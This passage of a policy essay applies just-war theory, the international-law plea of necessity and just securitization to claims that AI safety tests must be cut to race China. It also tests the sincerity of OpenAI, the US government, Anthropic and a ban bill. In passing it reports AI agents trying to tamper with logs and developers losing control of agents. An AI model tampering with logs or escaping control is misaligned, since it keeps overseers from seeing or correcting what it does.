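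Walzer's own example is the British bombing of German cities. After the fall of France in 1940, bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany itself, and they could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and that only a third of those, or about 22% of the force, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. To bomb Germany systematically, Britain had to aim at whole cities. He thinks its leaders could rightly commit this crime, whose harm was certain, for a chance to prevent the "immeasurable evil" of a Nazi victory, provided that they had looked for alternatives and that their fear was not "hysterical or self-serving".

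Walzer also argues that the excuse no longer held once Britain had other ways to win. Churchill observed in July 1942 that it did, because the Soviet Union had damaged the German army and America had entered the war. The bombing nevertheless grew, and most of the roughly 300,000 Germans it killed died after the emergency had passed. Its defenders now argued that it would shorten the war and save lives. Walzer answers that such calculations can justify breaking the rule only to prevent a disastrous defeat, never to make victory faster or more complete.

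Some critics think no emergency can justify such acts. Walzer condemns terrorism without exception, yet the early bombing was roughly what he means by terrorism, a deliberate attack on civilians for a political end. He partly concedes this when he says that leaders who order it must accept "the burdens of criminality". He thinks they may sacrifice themselves, but not their countrymen, to keep the moral law.

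Another criticism is that the test is too easy to pass. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that, by Walzer's description, every situation that justifies going to war is a supreme emergency, so the exception would cover every just war. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether an enemy could also invoke the exception. Americans who say that whoever wins in AI will dominate everyone else face this problem, because Chinese leaders who believed them could plead a supreme emergency too.

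The claim that American developers must cut safety tests to stay ahead of China does badly by Walzer's standard. China may be close to matching American models, but the disaster would be conquest or permanent subjection, and the evidence that this is close is much weaker. People who make the claim treat China's progress as proof that the disaster is near. The United States also has other ways to protect its position, including its large lead in computing power. The claim would be far stronger if spies found that a Chinese project was about to produce an AI that could disarm the United States, and that only the safety tests were delaying a defence.

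Failing Walzer's standard doesn't prove that cutting the tests would be wrong, however. He was writing about killing civilians on purpose, whereas a developer who skips a test only exposes people to a risk, so a less extreme danger might be enough to justify it. But those people would include citizens of countries that are not in the race.

### Necessity in international law

Governments can also plead necessity when they break a promise to another state. The rule is in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which a United Nations body of legal experts drafted. A state can use the plea only if:

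- its act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril;
- the act doesn't seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it made the promise, or of the international community as a whole;
- the promise doesn't rule out the plea;
- the state did not contribute to the situation.

The conditions are strict partly because a state can plead necessity against a country that has done nothing wrong. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* warns of a high risk of abuse and quotes the international lawyer James Crawford, who placed the plea at the "outer edge" of what international law tolerates.

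The best-known test of these conditions is a dispute over the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In May 1989, after fierce criticism at home, Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros, and in October it abandoned that dam. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity", arguing among other things that the dam would damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Czechoslovakia went ahead alone and in October 1992 diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory.

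In 1997 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but it was not convinced that the peril was real and imminent. Hungary had kept asking for more studies, and its own scientists had written that they did not know enough about the risks. The court held that "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough.

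Hungary also had alternatives. It could have regularly tipped gravel into the river below the dam to offset erosion, and treated river water for Budapest to drink. Both would have cost more, but the court did not accept cost as an excuse. Hungary had also helped to create the situation. It had signed the treaty, asked in 1983 for the work to slow down, agreed in February 1989 to speed it up, and stopped three months later. The court concluded that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the necessity had been genuine.

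The judges reached these conclusions without deciding whose ecological predictions were better. People arguing about AI could likewise assess a plea of necessity without settling whether China would dominate the world, because a cheaper or safer alternative can defeat the plea. The court also held that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions, yet officials take on that role when they cite secret evidence of a rival's progress.

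Article 25 would apply to safety tests only if a state owed them to other states. Suppose the United States and China had agreed by treaty to test every frontier model for 12 weeks, and the United States then let its companies stop after four for fear of falling behind. National security is clearly an essential interest, but the United States would have to prove that its security was in peril. It would also have to show that it could not keep its lead by more expensive means, such as hiring more testers or guarding its models against theft. The harm to others would probably be its biggest difficulty, because a loss of control would endanger every country. The more serious the danger that the tests guard against, the weaker the plea for cutting them short. A treaty designed to restrain a race might also exclude the plea altogether, because such a treaty is meant to deal with each side's fear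 of the other.

If the plea succeeded anyway, under Article 27 the duty to test would return as soon as the emergency ended. The article leaves open whether the state must pay for the damage. Hungary accepted that it would have had to compensate Czechoslovakia even if its plea had succeeded.

The plea of necessity is separate from self-defence, which governs the use of force, though the two are easy to confuse. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government that wanted to bomb a rival's data centre would have to justify the attack as self-defence. It could not invoke Article 25, because necessity never excuses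 a breach of the most basic norms of international law, which include the ban on aggression.

The plea has hardly any place in the conduct of war either. *Necessity defence*, an entry in the legal casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the laws of war were written for emergencies and allow the plea only where they expressly provide for it. If an army's badly tested targeting software led it to break those laws, the army could not plead that it had been in a race.

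### Just securitization

Rita Floyd has worked out when it is morally permissible to treat an issue as a threat to survival and respond with measures that most reasonable people would normally reject. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, sets out the criteria from her book *The Morality of Security*, which she modelled on the rules for a just war:

| Stage | What Floyd requires |
|---|---|
| Starting | A real threat to something's survival or essential character; a thing worth protecting because it serves basic human needs; a sincere intention to protect it; more expected good than harm; a better chance of success than less harmful options |
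| Conducting | Measures aimed only at the threat; measures that work and do as little harm as possible; respect for certain human rights |
| Ending | A prompt end once the threat is gone; ideally a public announcement, with the measures stopping at once; steps to keep the emergency from coming back |

Floyd requires the threat to be real, because only a real threat can justify breaking the rules. The founders of securitization theory left aside the question of whether the threat was real. Floyd also requires sincerity, which Article 25 does not. An official who cited a genuine Chinese threat only to win a contract would fail her test, even if the country needed the measure.

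By Floyd's standard, the same claim about China can rest on protecting American democracy, but not on protecting an AI company's market share. The threat must also be sufficiently probable, and the evidence is thinnest on this point. When officials weigh good against harm, the only good they may count is protection from China, not export earnings, jobs or prestige. Cutting tests must be more likely than milder measures to provide that protection. Even if the claim met all these conditions, it would justify shorter testing only for the models that matter to the threat. Pete Hegseth's instruction to a whole department to accept imperfect alignment would be hard to defend on this basis, because much military software has nothing to do with a race for survival.

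Floyd leaves out one familiar requirement of just war, that force be a last resort. She holds that a government *may* act once it meets her criteria for starting, but is *obliged* to act only when ordinary politics has failed. *When is securitization morally required* calls last resort "the must cause for the obligation to securitize". The distinction matters because people who appeal to necessity nearly always say "must". A senator who says that Congress must drop a safety rule is claiming a duty, so he needs to show that milder measures have failed, not just that dropping the rule looks like the best option.

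The criminologist Ian Loader, who replied to Floyd in the same symposium, doubts that anyone will use her criteria in an emergency. To apply them, officials have to gather evidence and compare possible futures, which takes time, and declaring an emergency means claiming there is no time. He adds that officials often deny they are declaring one. This is a serious problem if the criteria are meant to guide decisions, but less so if citizens use them to judge decisions afterwards. Governments could also do part of the assessment before any crisis by writing down what would count as proof that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

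### Where the standards agree and where AI strains them

Walzer, the international lawyers and Floyd all give great weight to alternatives. Article 25 is the strictest, because it rules out the plea if there is any other adequate way to protect the interest. Walzer would give up the bombing for "even a reasonable chance of another way", and Floyd compares the chances of each option. The talks between Washington and Beijing about an emergency notification system for AI are some evidence that other options exist, though such a system alone would not protect anyone's lead.

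All three standards also limit how much harm a plea can excuse and how long the permission lasts. In Walzer's view, Britain's permission ended in 1942, when it had other ways to win. Appeals to necessity in AI seldom include comparable limits. Staying ahead has no end point, unlike winning a war or finishing a dam, so a rule suspended for that purpose could stay suspended indefinitely.

The requirement that a danger be imminent is hard to apply to AI. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, the first clear proof that a rival has a decisive advantage might come too late to respond to. The International Court of Justice has said that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain to happen, but nobody can show that a Chinese victory or an AI catastrophe is certain.

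This counts against advocates of restraint as much as advocates of speed. Hungary was in much the same position as someone who wants to halt AI development today. It had promised to build something, came to fear that the result would do irreversible damage, and could not prove it. A country that broke a treaty to stop an AI project might lose for the same reason.

Many people think the answer to such uncertainty is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against grave harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the unsettled scientific debate about the threat from AI could itself require precautionary regulation. This uncertainty is a sensible reason to add safeguards but a poor reason to remove them, because removing them creates another uncertain and possibly catastrophic risk.

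A better way to adapt the idea of imminence is to ask how long one can wait and still respond. Suppose a rival will finish a dangerous system in 12 months and the response takes four. The government can gather evidence for eight months before it has to choose. On this view, building a chip factory or securing a laboratory may be urgent years before the danger arrives, because both take so long. Skipping a test takes no time, so if testing delays only the release of a model, a developer can keep its tests until the emergency arrives and drop them then. The case for cutting them early is stronger if they also delay training.

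The rule that a state cannot plead necessity if it helped create the peril is also hard to apply. If American haste has helped speed up China's developers, a government that encouraged that haste might lose its plea under the court's reasoning in the Danube case, even if the danger were real. That is fair to governments in court but harsh on their citizens, who would be in just as much danger whoever had caused it.

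Walzer's discussion of Hiroshima suggests a better way to use the rule. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, defended the atomic bomb as a way to avoid even greater slaughter. Walzer points out that the Americans were threatening much of that slaughter themselves, through fire-bombing and the demand for unconditional surrender, so they could have prevented it by demanding less. By the same reasoning, if China would slow down when the United States did, the United States can't cite China's speed as a reason to hurry. If China would now carry on regardless, who started the race matters little to what the United States should do, although it still matters to who is to blame.

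### What binds a company

Most of this law does not apply to AI companies. The International Law Commission wrote its articles for states and did not cover the responsibility of other bodies. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company is using governmental powers that the law gives it, or is acting on the state's instructions or under its control. A developer that shortens its own tests because a competitor has done so meets neither condition. If the Pentagon ordered the company to skip the tests, the United States might be responsible for the result.

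Walzer's exception doesn't extend to companies either. He thinks a person in mortal danger may attack only the attacker, and that only political communities may ever attack anyone else, because a whole people's survival is at stake. An AI company is not a people, and it can go bankrupt without threatening a people's survival. Its executives might say they are protecting the nation, but nobody elected them to decide which risks the nation should take.

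Floyd's theory applies most widely, since she allows groups other than states to take emergency measures. An AI company could in principle meet her criteria, but she offers moral guidance that no court enforces. Ordinary domestic law does bind a company, and can make it liable for the harm it causes. Scott Bessent's refusal to let the government shield AI companies from that liability fits with Article 27, under which even a state with a valid excuse may have to pay for the damage.

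## Signs that a claim of necessity is strategic

Rita Floyd requires anyone who declares an emergency to be sincere. Outsiders cannot observe sincerity directly, so they have to judge it from what speakers ask for, what else they support and what they are willing to lose. Six tests help, and anyone who follows the news can apply them, though each can mislead.

### Six tests

Under the *specification* test, someone who fears a rival's progress should be able to say what the rival leads in, by how much, and what harm would follow. People who have thought hard about a danger usually know these details, and others can check them. But a good lobbyist can write a precise memo about an imaginary threat, and an engineer who is frightened of a real threat may describe it vaguely.

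The *reversal* test is to ask what finding would end the measure. If we must hurry to catch up when a rival leads and to stay ahead when we lead, the rival's position doesn't affect the conclusion. The Manhattan Project's leaders failed this test when they continued after learning that Germany had no bomb. Officials sometimes have a good reason to keep their threshold secret, though, because a rival who knew it could stay just below it.

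The *prior preference* test checks whether the speaker wanted the measure before naming the rival. For example, a company that has lobbied for lower taxes for 20 years may start claiming that lower taxes will stop China. A prior preference is a reason for suspicion, but people can have two good reasons for wanting the same thing, just as a doctor who recommends exercise to everyone can sincerely recommend it for a new disease.

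*Consistency* means backing the other measures that the threat would require, especially those that bring the speaker no benefit. If a man asks his neighbours to pay for a fence because burglars are coming, but leaves his own front door open, they may doubt his warning. This test can be unfair to governments and large companies, where inconsistency may reflect internal disagreement. The speaker may also have a view of the threat that justifies omitting some measures.

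The *cost* test is whether the speaker gives something up. Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if it requires no sacrifice and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. Cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a passenger tells the driver that the light is red. It is much less informative when the speaker profits from being believed. A *costly signal* is an act that requires a greater sacrifice than someone who didn't believe the claim would accept.

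Suppose a company can win a $10 million contract by persuading the government that China is a threat. If it gives up $2 million of Chinese business to look convincing, it still comes out $8 million ahead, so a company that didn't believe its own warning would do the same. Giving up $15 million would leave that company $5 million worse off, so the larger sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity. But outsiders seldom know about all the rewards, such as goodwill in Washington.

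The last test, *independent checking*, is whether someone without a stake in the claim can see the evidence. A speaker who expects the evidence to hold up has less reason to hide it. But there are sometimes good reasons for secrecy. Eisenhower was right that there was no bomber gap, but he could not publish the spy-plane photographs that supported him.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 80% of sincere speakers would pass a certain test, as would 30% of strategic speakers, who would drop the claim of necessity if it stopped being useful. Among 100 speakers of each kind, 110 would pass, and 80 of those would be sincere. A pass therefore raises the chance that a speaker is sincere from 50% to about 73%. A failure lowers it to about 22%, since only 20 of the 90 who fail are sincere.

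Passing a second test of the same quality would raise the figure to about 88%, but only if the two tests were independent. The cost and consistency tests often aren't, because a company can pass both by deciding to stop selling to China. The tests also become less informative once lobbyists know about them, because lobbyists can add a few specifics and an expiry date to any request. If 60% of strategic speakers learned to pass a test, passing it would raise a 50% prior probability that the speaker is sincere to only 57%.

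All these percentages are invented, and many speakers are sincere and strategic at once, so adding up passes and failures into a score would be a mistake. The tests are more useful for finding the part of a claim that needs explaining.

### Three cases

| Test | OpenAI's policy submission, 2025 | US government: a race for dominance, and chip sales to China | Anthropic: chip controls and limited pacing |
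|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Partial: a rival and a harm, but no measure of what each request would add | Partial: Bessent gives a lead in months, Trump says only that the winner wins | Pass: a lead in models of 12 to 24 months, with named harms |
| Reversal | Fail: no finding would end the requests | Fail: large and small leads both call for speed | Partial: pacing has a limit, chip controls have no clear end |
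| Prior preference | Fail on copyright | Fail on deregulation, pass on chip sales | Partial: it wanted caution before, but also wanted to build |
| Consistency | Weak pass | Fail in 2025, unless Chinese dependence protects America; better now | Mostly pass |
| Cost | Fail: every request would help OpenAI | Fail in 2025, partial pass now | Partial: it gave up customers and delayed releases, but chip controls cost it nothing |
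| Independent checking | Partial | Partial | Partial |

### OpenAI's requests

OpenAI cited China in all its proposals to the Trump administration in March 2025. On copyright, it wrote that if Chinese developers could train on anything and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". It did not estimate how much of the American lead depended on copyrighted books, or say what change in China's position would make looser rules unnecessary.

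OpenAI also had reasons besides American competitiveness to want rules that allow training on copyrighted work. In January 2024, after the *New York Times* had sued it, OpenAI defended such training as fair use and mentioned competitiveness only in passing. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how AI companies more widely moved from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about China as they sought government support. But she also finds in Sam Altman's early writings a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game, so he may have started to stress a belief he already held because it had become useful.

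OpenAI does better on consistency. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) reports that no major technology company asked in that round of submissions for China to get leading American AI hardware. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) notes that OpenAI also shuts out Chinese users. Neither choice cost OpenAI much money, because it doesn't sell chips and Chinese rules on political content would have made its chatbot hard to sell in China anyway.

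Anyone could download DeepSeek's models and check whether China was close behind, but OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders couldn't check how much worse its models would be without the disputed books.

OpenAI can fairly say that it was answering a question about American dominance, and that a company convinced of AI's importance would want data centres with or without a rival. The tests don't settle whether OpenAI fears China, but they give little reason to think that it made its copyright request because of that fear.

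### Chip sales to China

The US government does worst on the consistency test. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and three months later it let them resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The same month, the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term protested that the sales endangered America's "economic and military edge in artificial intelligence".

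In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. The scale became public only on 19 November 2026, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon listed some buyers only after they got their licences.

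An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so if all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal Huawei's entire output for 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. The true figure would differ somewhat because the licences also covered chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. The licence records are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, the Chinese government let in the first H200s case by case, but made buyers keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

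By November about 600,000 chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, after selling $2.4 billion of chips from the H200 family there in a single quarter. Interim chief executive Colette Kress, who had just replaced Jensen Huang, gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

The government explains the sales by arguing that Chinese dependence on American hardware is an advantage. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". A country that relies on American chips is vulnerable to a cut-off in a crisis. Huang, who makes the same case for Nvidia, argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia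 halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Someone who holds this theory can fear China and sell it chips without contradiction, especially since the administration kept Nvidia's best chips off the Chinese market.

The 25% charge is harder to explain. It makes American chips more expensive, which would work against an effort to make Chinese buyers dependent on them, and it doesn't make the chips any safer if they are dangerous. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. That seems careless if he was worried about where the chips would end up, but he would also have had reason to hurry if he wanted Chinese buyers to become dependent on them before Huawei improved.

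The theory has not worked well so far. According to Phenomenal World, Lutnick's remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy H20s. Beijing later restricted H200s too. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. These setbacks don't make Lutnick insincere, and if anything, Beijing's refusal suggests that Chinese leaders also thought dependence would give Washington an advantage.

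American policy became stricter in mid-November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting out advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. Sellers now need a licence if a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, whereas the same department had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent alone. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule three days before the other committee published the approvals, saying that America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

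Part of the inconsistency comes from treating the government as one speaker. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. Officials who fear Chinese AI and officials who want to sell to China may both be sincere, and may have prevailed at different times.

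The new rule is also the closest the government has come to passing the cost test. The investment bank Jefferies expects it to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia would bear that loss rather than the government, but an administration that cared only about pleasing the industry would not have imposed the rule.

The president's own statements do poorly on specification and reversal. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America leads China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scott Bessent had put the lead at three to six months. A long lead could justify more caution than a short one, but Trump and his officials have mostly drawn the same conclusion from both.

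Trump's dislike of regulation also predates the argument about an AI race. In 2017, when few people in Washington were talking about such a race, he ordered agencies to drop two rules for every new one. His support for selling chips to China is newer. His first administration complained that China had grown strong through access to American innovation. Nvidia lobbied hard for the sales, and it may have persuaded him.

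Outsiders can see some of the evidence only because members of Congress insisted. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, used powers under an export control law to publish licences granted by an administration from his own party. Those records don't show how many chips reached China.

### Anthropic's two requests

Anthropic describes what it fears in more detail than OpenAI or the White House, and even says how long a lead it wants. Dario Amodei would pace AI development only while the American lead lasts, and he has named a finding that would make Anthropic stop building AI. Chip controls have no such end point, because if China built a strong chip industry despite them, that could be taken as a reason either to tighten them or to drop them.

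Prior preference is hard to judge here because nobody could have wanted to keep chips from China before seeing China as a threat. Anthropic's caution predates its argument about a race, as its 2023 promise to pause shows. But it also wanted to build frontier models from the start, and citing the threat from China lets it keep building them while warning that they are dangerous.

Babic and Wong accuse Amodei of stressing safety at home while stoking an arms race abroad. Anthropic says chip controls provide the time that caution needs, which is a coherent plan. But a company that only wanted weaker competitors and cheaper chips would also support the controls, so whether Anthropic uses that time to be cautious is better evidence of its motives.

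Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and asked for laws that would bind it, though a slowdown is easiest for the leading company to accept. It has also given up its Chinese-owned customers, which is some evidence that it fears China.

The company's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons was also expensive, but it suggests that Anthropic cares how people use its AI, not that it fears China. An official could even cite the refusal as evidence that the company doesn't fear China, since someone who dreaded Chinese dominance might give the American military whatever it wanted. Anthropic could reply that it objects to the same abuses whichever government commits them.

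Outsiders can check Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers are short of computing power, and the chip counts support it. They can check much less of what Anthropic says about distillation, because the best evidence is in the company's own records of who used its models and how.

### The call for a ban

People who cite extinction to stop AI also appeal to necessity. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

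The ban is meant to address a clear harm, that AI could take power from humanity, but its scope is less clear. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and some people would say that today's models already do. It would also cover systems with "precursor" traits such as the ability to deceive people, which OpenAI's agents arguably showed when they tried to tamper with logs in July.

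Unlike the ban, the pause passes the reversal test, because it ends when the rules are in place. No finding about safety would lift the ban, though a later Congress could repeal it.

Sanders already opposed data centres before he proposed the ban, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". A pause would give him something he wanted anyway, much as looser copyright rules would for OpenAI.

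The bill is consistent with its sponsors' claim of necessity. If AI threatens everyone, it is dangerous wherever anyone builds it, and the bill requires the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent its development abroad.

The sponsors of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence risked little, because it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Some of its supporters could be risking more. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it under their own names, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill would halt their employers' main project, so they are probably sincere.

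Outside investigators confirmed the attack on Hugging Face that the sponsors cite. That supports the claim that developers can temporarily lose control of their agents, but extinction is a much larger claim, and nobody can check it the same way.

ITIF (2026), a think tank for technology policy, called the ban "a profound mistake" because advanced AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs. This objection is about the benefits the ban could prevent, and its strength doesn't depend on the sponsors' motives.

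### Sincerity, truth and the price of a mistake

Most of the tests assess the speaker's motives, which don't change what a rival can do. Scholz says publicly that the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe, which is good evidence that he believes it but much weaker evidence that he is right. Specification and independent checking come closest to testing whether a claim is true, because they give other people a claim to examine and the means to do so.

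Sincerity matters more when the speaker knows something that others don't. Only OpenAI's staff know what its unreleased models can do, so if they seem sincerely frightened, that is useful evidence for outsiders. But a senator who fears Chinese data centres has no special knowledge of them, so it makes more sense to look up how many chips they have than to study his motives.

How much proof to demand also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *F* the loss from acting on a false alarm, and *M* the loss from failing to act against a real threat. Acting is better if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently, if *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

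Suppose that missing a real threat would do 90 units of harm. If the proposed measure is better protection against the theft of models, acting on a false alarm wastes some money and might do 10 units of harm, so the measure is justified if the threat is at least 10% likely to be real. If the measure is skipping safety tests, acting on a false alarm needlessly exposes everyone to a dangerous model. If that does 60 units of harm, the threat has to be at least 40% likely. The numbers are again invented, but they show why "better safe than sorry" can't settle whether to take a precaution that is itself dangerous.

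A speaker who fails several tests can still be right, so a failure is a reason to look for better evidence rather than to dismiss the claim. Meanwhile, a government can take the precautions that require few resources. Repeated false alarms also make people slower to believe a true one.

### Who could run the tests

Intelligence agencies can see evidence that the public can't. They could regularly estimate China's position in AI and record every agency's dissent, as they did for Soviet missiles in 1960. Readers could then see who disagrees and which agency stands to gain. A public summary should include the dissents, so that a politician who quotes only the most alarming estimate is easier to catch. The organisers also have to avoid choosing reviewers for their opinions, which was the Senate's complaint about Team B.

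Government institutes and independent evaluators can test models, and have already corrected some claims about how close China is. A draft federal bill would cover both the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and "independent verification organizations", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The reliability of these organisations would depend largely on who pays them, because a developer that can choose its own examiner will be tempted to choose a lenient one. They also couldn't help establish intentions, because a model's test scores don't reveal them.

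Congress can force the government to disclose records. Mast released the licences, and in July Senator Elizabeth Warren invoked a legal power to demand information about how chip controls are enforced (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026)). Politicians have their own interests, but rivals in Congress have a motive to look for information the administration would rather not disclose.

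Expiry dates would build the reversal test into the law. If Congress suspended a safety rule for 12 months because of a Chinese lead, the suspension would lapse unless its supporters came back with fresh evidence. Supporters often do seek renewal, and legislators often grant it without much scrutiny. In the Patriot Act of 2001, passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date works better if the law also specifies what evidence a renewal requires and who, other than the measure's supporters, must confirm it.
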